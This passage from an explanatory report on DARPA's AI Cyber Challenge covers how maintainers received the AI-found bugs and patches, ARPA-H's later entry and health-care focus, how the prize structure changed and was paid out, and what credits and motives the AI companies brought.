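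Maintainers do not always want to hear about a bug, even one that engineers can reproduce. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so they do not treat such a crash as a security flaw. OSS-Fuzz had already reported one of the other bugs. Some projects had fixed theirs before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had given them new fuzzing harnesses, which found the same bugs. Woeste suggests that the systems should read a project's security policy before reporting anything. That would be easy to add, but the contest gave teams little reason to do it because the organisers decided what counted as a flaw.

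After the final, DARPA also paid teams to offer their help to maintainers. Carney said that some of the resulting patches were nearly identical to the ones maintainers eventually adopted, but he was describing the best cases. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20 to 40% of them to be wrong, although all the wrong ones had passed every automatic check. Choosing among patches from several systems usually worked at least as well as using the best single system, but a person still had to read the patch, and for many projects that person is a volunteer. In the AIxCC cases, OSTIF and Ada Logics did much of the checking, so how well this works on a larger scale depends partly on who will pay for it.

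### ARPA-H joins in March 2024

ARPA-H joined the contest on 21 March 2024, more than seven months after the launch, though it is sometimes taken for a founder. The releases that DARPA, the White House and the Linux Foundation issued on 9 August 2023 mention neither ARPA-H nor health care. Their examples were things like power grids, transport and finance.

Later official statements make it easy to assume, wrongly, that ARPA-H was involved from the start. DARPA's program page describes a contest launched in 2023 that unites AI companies "with DARPA and ARPA-H", and puts health care at the centre of critical infrastructure. At the final in August 2025, O'Neill credited both agencies with leading the challenge "over the past two years", but ARPA-H had been involved for less than 17 months.

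ARPA-H contributed health care expertise and $20 million, some for prizes and the rest to help move the technology into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment. Its director at the time, Renee Wegrzyn, pointed to recent cyberattacks on health care and argued that off-the-shelf tools "aren't cutting it". The announcement came during the crisis caused by the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of American medicine, and cited the government's investigation of the attack. DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, added that failures in water, energy or transport can also stop a hospital from treating patients.

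ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* later made the case in terms of patients, reporting a 300% rise in ransomware attacks on health care over a decade. Such attacks force hospitals to send patients elsewhere, which the agency linked to an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases. These figures are good reasons to protect hospitals, but they don't show how much fixing code would help. Ransomware gangs also get in with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, which patching a library would not prevent.

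The known results for health care are modest so far. The final included three projects built for health care: dcm4che, the medical image archive Dicoogle, and healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts health records into a common format. The organisers planted no flaws in any of them, so the headline scores don't cover health-specific software. The systems could still look for real flaws in these projects, and OSTIF lists healthcare-data-harmonization among the projects where they found some. Hospitals should also benefit from repairs to general-purpose libraries once the patches reach them.

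Part of the $1.4 million offered at the final was meant for work on hospital systems, but ARPA-H's account of the event names no hospital or device maker that had adopted the technology. Jennifer Roberts, who directs the agency's work on resilient systems, told reporters that day that the problem was overwhelming and that the results meant "maybe we can actually secure networks — maybe".

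## The prizes, the two tracks and what the AI companies gave

DARPA's original plan for AIxCC, from August 2023, offered two ways to enter. In the Funded Track, up to seven small businesses would get $1 million each. DARPA would choose them from proposals to Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that pays small companies to do research. Everyone else could register for the Open Track and compete without DARPA money. DARPA had already revised the prize structure once by the time ARPA-H added $20 million to AIxCC in March 2024.

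Teams from both tracks would then compete in a qualifying event in spring 2024, which would cut the field to at most 20 for the semifinal at DEF CON that August. Up to five semifinalists would win $2 million each and advance to the final at DEF CON 2025, where the prizes would be $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third.

Launch reports gave different totals for this money, but they are all consistent. The five semifinal prizes total $10 million and the final prizes $8.5 million, which together make the $18.5 million in the Linux Foundation's release. Adams rounded this up to "nearly $20 million", and *White House Launches AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, rounded it up to "almost $20 million". The $7 million for the small businesses brings the total to $25.5million, which Infosecurity Magazine gave as $25 million.

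An Open Track team that won both rounds would have received $6 million, and a Funded Track team $7 million. The timing of the extra million mattered more than the amount, because a Funded Track team would get it before having a working system. An Open Track team would get nothing until August 2024, and then only if it finished in the top five.

### Paying teams halfway through

Adams said that the semifinal winners would "have the opportunity to spend a year advancing their technology", according to Dark Reading. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the $2 million prize pays for eight of them. Without it, a team would have had to fund the year itself and hope to win the money back in the final. The final's $8.5 million comes to $1.7 million for each of five finalists, so an average team spending $2 million would expect to lose money. A large company might accept that, but a university group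 or a small business probably couldn't.

Paying at the semifinal also let DARPA see working systems before it paid for the most expensive year of development. It had done the same in the Cyber Grand Challenge, with smaller payments of $750,000. For AIxCC, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) also required any team that accepted a semifinal prize to agree to publish both its semifinal and its final system as open source. Most finalists would win nothing more in the final, so a condition attached only to the final prizes would not have covered them.

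DARPA did not have to award every prize. To win money in either round, a system had to beat both most of its rivals and a baseline of the best publicly available tools.

### Who could enter

Infosecurity Magazine reported at the launch that each team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident. The 2024 rules kept this condition and required the team's official contact to be a US citizen or permanent resident. The other members could be of any nationality, and of any age with a parent's permission. The rules barred government bodies, DARPA's staff and their households, and the AI companies that were helping to run the contest.

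These rules let in teams with much of their expertise abroad. Team Atlanta combined Georgia Tech with Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Theori had staff in the United States and South Korea.

The small-business money had stricter conditions. A recipient had to be a company incorporated in the United States, with its main place of business there. This did not keep universities out entirely. AIxCC's list of the seven recipients includes Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, which Zhang and colleagues class as academic teams. They entered through companies called Shellphish Support Syndicate and Net Shield LLC.

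### What changed after the launch

The Funded Track never went ahead in its original form. DARPA moved the deadline from 19 September to 3 October 2023. On 26 October it reopened applications with a new deadline and edited its launch release to match. On 13 December it cancelled the SBIR solicitation and replaced the Funded Track with a Small Business Track.

The new track still offered up to seven companies $1 million each, but as prizes for the best plans. Each company submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages. A panel of government experts gave 35% of the marks for evidence of feasibility and 35% for the technical approach. Companies had until 15 January 2024 to apply, and those that had applied to the Funded Track could reuse their material. DARPA (2024) announced the seven winners on 11 March.

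DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) also made the qualifying event part of the semifinal and raised the number of finalists from five to seven.

| Stage | Plan of August 2023 | Plan of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | up to 7 × $1 million in research funding | up to 7 × $1 million in prizes |
| Qualifying event | spring 2024, up to 20 teams go through | none |
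| Semifinal, August 2024 | up to 5 × $2 million | up to 7 × $2 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | the same |
| Total | $25.5 million | $29.5 million |

DARPA said that merging the two events would allow broad participation and give teams enough time to build good systems. The merger helped Open Track teams, which no longer had to get through an early cut without funding. All 42 accepted teams could try for the semifinal prizes. But the small businesses may have lost some time. DARPA scheduled their payments for 18 March 2024, which left them about four months to use the money before the 15 July deadline for all teams to submit their systems.

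### Who received the money

The prizes that each team won add up to the promised total:

| Team, in order of finish | Small-business prize | Semifinal | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | – | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Trail of Bits | $1m | $2m | $3m | $6m |
| Theori | – | $2m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | – | $2m | – | $2m |
| Shellphish | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
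| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
| Lacrosse | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
| Three small businesses that missed the final | $3m | – | – | $3m |
| Total | $7m | $14m | $8.5m | $29.5m |

Trail of Bits won as much as the overall winner because it also received a small-business prize. The fourth-place team received less than the three teams ranked below it. An accuracy penalty dropped Theori behind Trail of Bits, which cost Theori $1.5 million.

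Four of the seven small-business winners reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 teams. The early money may have helped, but DARPA had picked those seven because their plans looked strong, so they would probably have done better than average anyway. The three finalists without the early money came first, third and fourth, which suggests that a good team didn't need it. The three small businesses that missed the final kept their $1 million each and did not have to publish anything, because only finalists had to release their code.

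### The final total and ARPA-H's money

The increase in prize money from $25.5 million to $29.5 million came entirely from the two extra semifinal prizes. DARPA announced the increase three months before ARPA-H joined, so ARPA-H's money was not the reason for it.

In March 2024 DARPA described its partnership with ARPA-H as expanding the prize pool, but the advertised total did not rise. DARPA (2024) still put it at $29.5 million after the semifinal, and DARPA (2025) put it at "more than $29 million" in March 2025. ARPA-H may have paid for some of the prizes DARPA had already announced, which would have saved DARPA money without giving the teams any more.

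In August 2025, the agencies added $1.4 million to the prize pool, which they would pay out in steps as teams showed that critical infrastructure organisations were using their tools (Sabin, 2025, *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*). If teams earned all of it, the total would be $30.9 million.

On OpenSSF's blog, Woeste put the total prize money at $30.5 million without giving a breakdown. That is $1 million more than DARPA's figure of $29.5 million, and adding the $1.4 million does not explain the difference. DARPA's figure is safer because its parts are known and add up.

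### What the AI companies promised and delivered

At the launch, DARPA promised that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would make their "cutting-edge technology and expertise available" to competitors, but it did not put a value on their contributions. In December 2023 it specified that competitors would get credits for language models and computing, and added that the companies would help design the challenges.

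For the semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $5,000 in credits to use its models. Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. DARPA's March 2025 release lists Microsoft's credits as $5,000 per team too, but DARPA's closing account in August 2025 gives no amount for them.

For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams, along with technical support. Microsoft provided expertise to the organisers and the teams. Each team could also spend $85,000 on Azure computing in the scored round, but DARPA does not list this among Microsoft's contributions. DARPA also does not mention any challenges designed by the companies in its closing account, though the organisers may have used some of Microsoft's advice when designing the challenges.

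Sabin, who covers cybersecurity for Axios, reported that each of the four companies had given more than $1 million in credits. DARPA's figures are more reliable, since it ran the contest and published the amount per team. The three donations for the final add up to $1.05 million, so Sabin may have mistaken the combined total for each company's share.

The credits were small compared with the prizes. The $1.05 million in credits for the final was less than 4% of the $29.5 million in prize money. Even if all 42 teams received $20,000 in credits for the semifinal, the companies' total would be about $1.9 million, or 6% of the prize money. The credits probably cost the companies less than that, because these figures count their own services at list price. The companies also gave staff time, which is harder to value.

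The credits mattered most to Open Track teams before the semifinal. A team with no DARPA money could use $15,000 in model credits to find out what worked, and the companies' help may have been its only outside support. A finalist had already won $2 million, so its $150,000 in credits was useful but unlikely to decide whether it could compete.

The teams also did not need much of this money in the final. Each could spend up to $50,000 on language models in the scored round, or $350,000 across all the teams, but according to Carney's slides they spent a combined $82,000. Zhang and colleagues found that the teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. This does not prove that spending more would have helped the others, since a system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring.

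Google's credits seem to have had the least effect on the final. Teams spent about $5,000 on models that were not from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that total covered both Google's Gemini models and those of xAI, which was not a partner in the contest. Every finalist's three most-used models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Teams may have used Gemini more while developing their systems.

### Why the companies took part

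Anthropic's Michael Sellitto was optimistic at the launch because of how fast AI had spread among programmers. He told Dark Reading that nobody had used it to write code two years earlier, and that many programmers now used it in their daily work.

Two days later, on 11 August, Sellitto joined the panel that Adams moderated at DEF CON. DEF CON's *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative* lists the other speakers as Heather Adkins of Google, Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind, Dave Weston of Microsoft, Matthew Knight of OpenAI and Omkhar Arasaratnam of OpenSSF. They were to discuss the competition and the security problems facing companies and the open-source community. The six speakers had 20 minutes, or about three minutes each, and there seems to be no published record of what they said. Apart from Sellitto, who worked on policy, the companies' representatives all held senior security jobs,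 and their own teams could use the kind of tools the competition was meant to produce.

The companies later gave their reasons on the contest's website. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted in AIxCC's *Anthropic* that language models would "unlock vulnerability discovery" in new ways within a few years. In AIxCC's *Google*, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said the company already used AI to detect attackers on its networks and to protect Gmail from spam, and described the contest as a way to support further research.

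These reasons are plausible, but the companies also had an interest in good publicity, only weeks after making their voluntary commitments to the White House. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) named all four directly below its headline, before DARPA had announced what any of them would give. For a company of this size, $350,000 in credits is a very low price for such publicity.

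The AI companies also stood to gain customers. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists encouraging the "growth and adaptation" of AI models for security work as an official aim. The duty to publish code did not cover commercial products that a system relied on, so anyone can download the winning systems, but running them as their teams did means paying for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The companies could also see how expert security teams used their products, without having to open up any of their own technology.

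The deal could still be a good one for the competitors. They were free to choose other models, and some did. They also kept their prizes and whatever they learned, and Kim's team might have given up on language models for longer if it couldn't have tested each new one cheaply.

The clearest harm was to the development of open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Two finalists trained such models for the contest, but only one used its model in the final. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training being more expensive and less certain to work than writing prompts for the best commercial models. Free credits made the commercial models even cheaper to use. A system built on open models could have been more useful to volunteer maintainers, who may not be able to afford commercial ones, and the researchers suggest that a future contest should have a separate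 open-model track.
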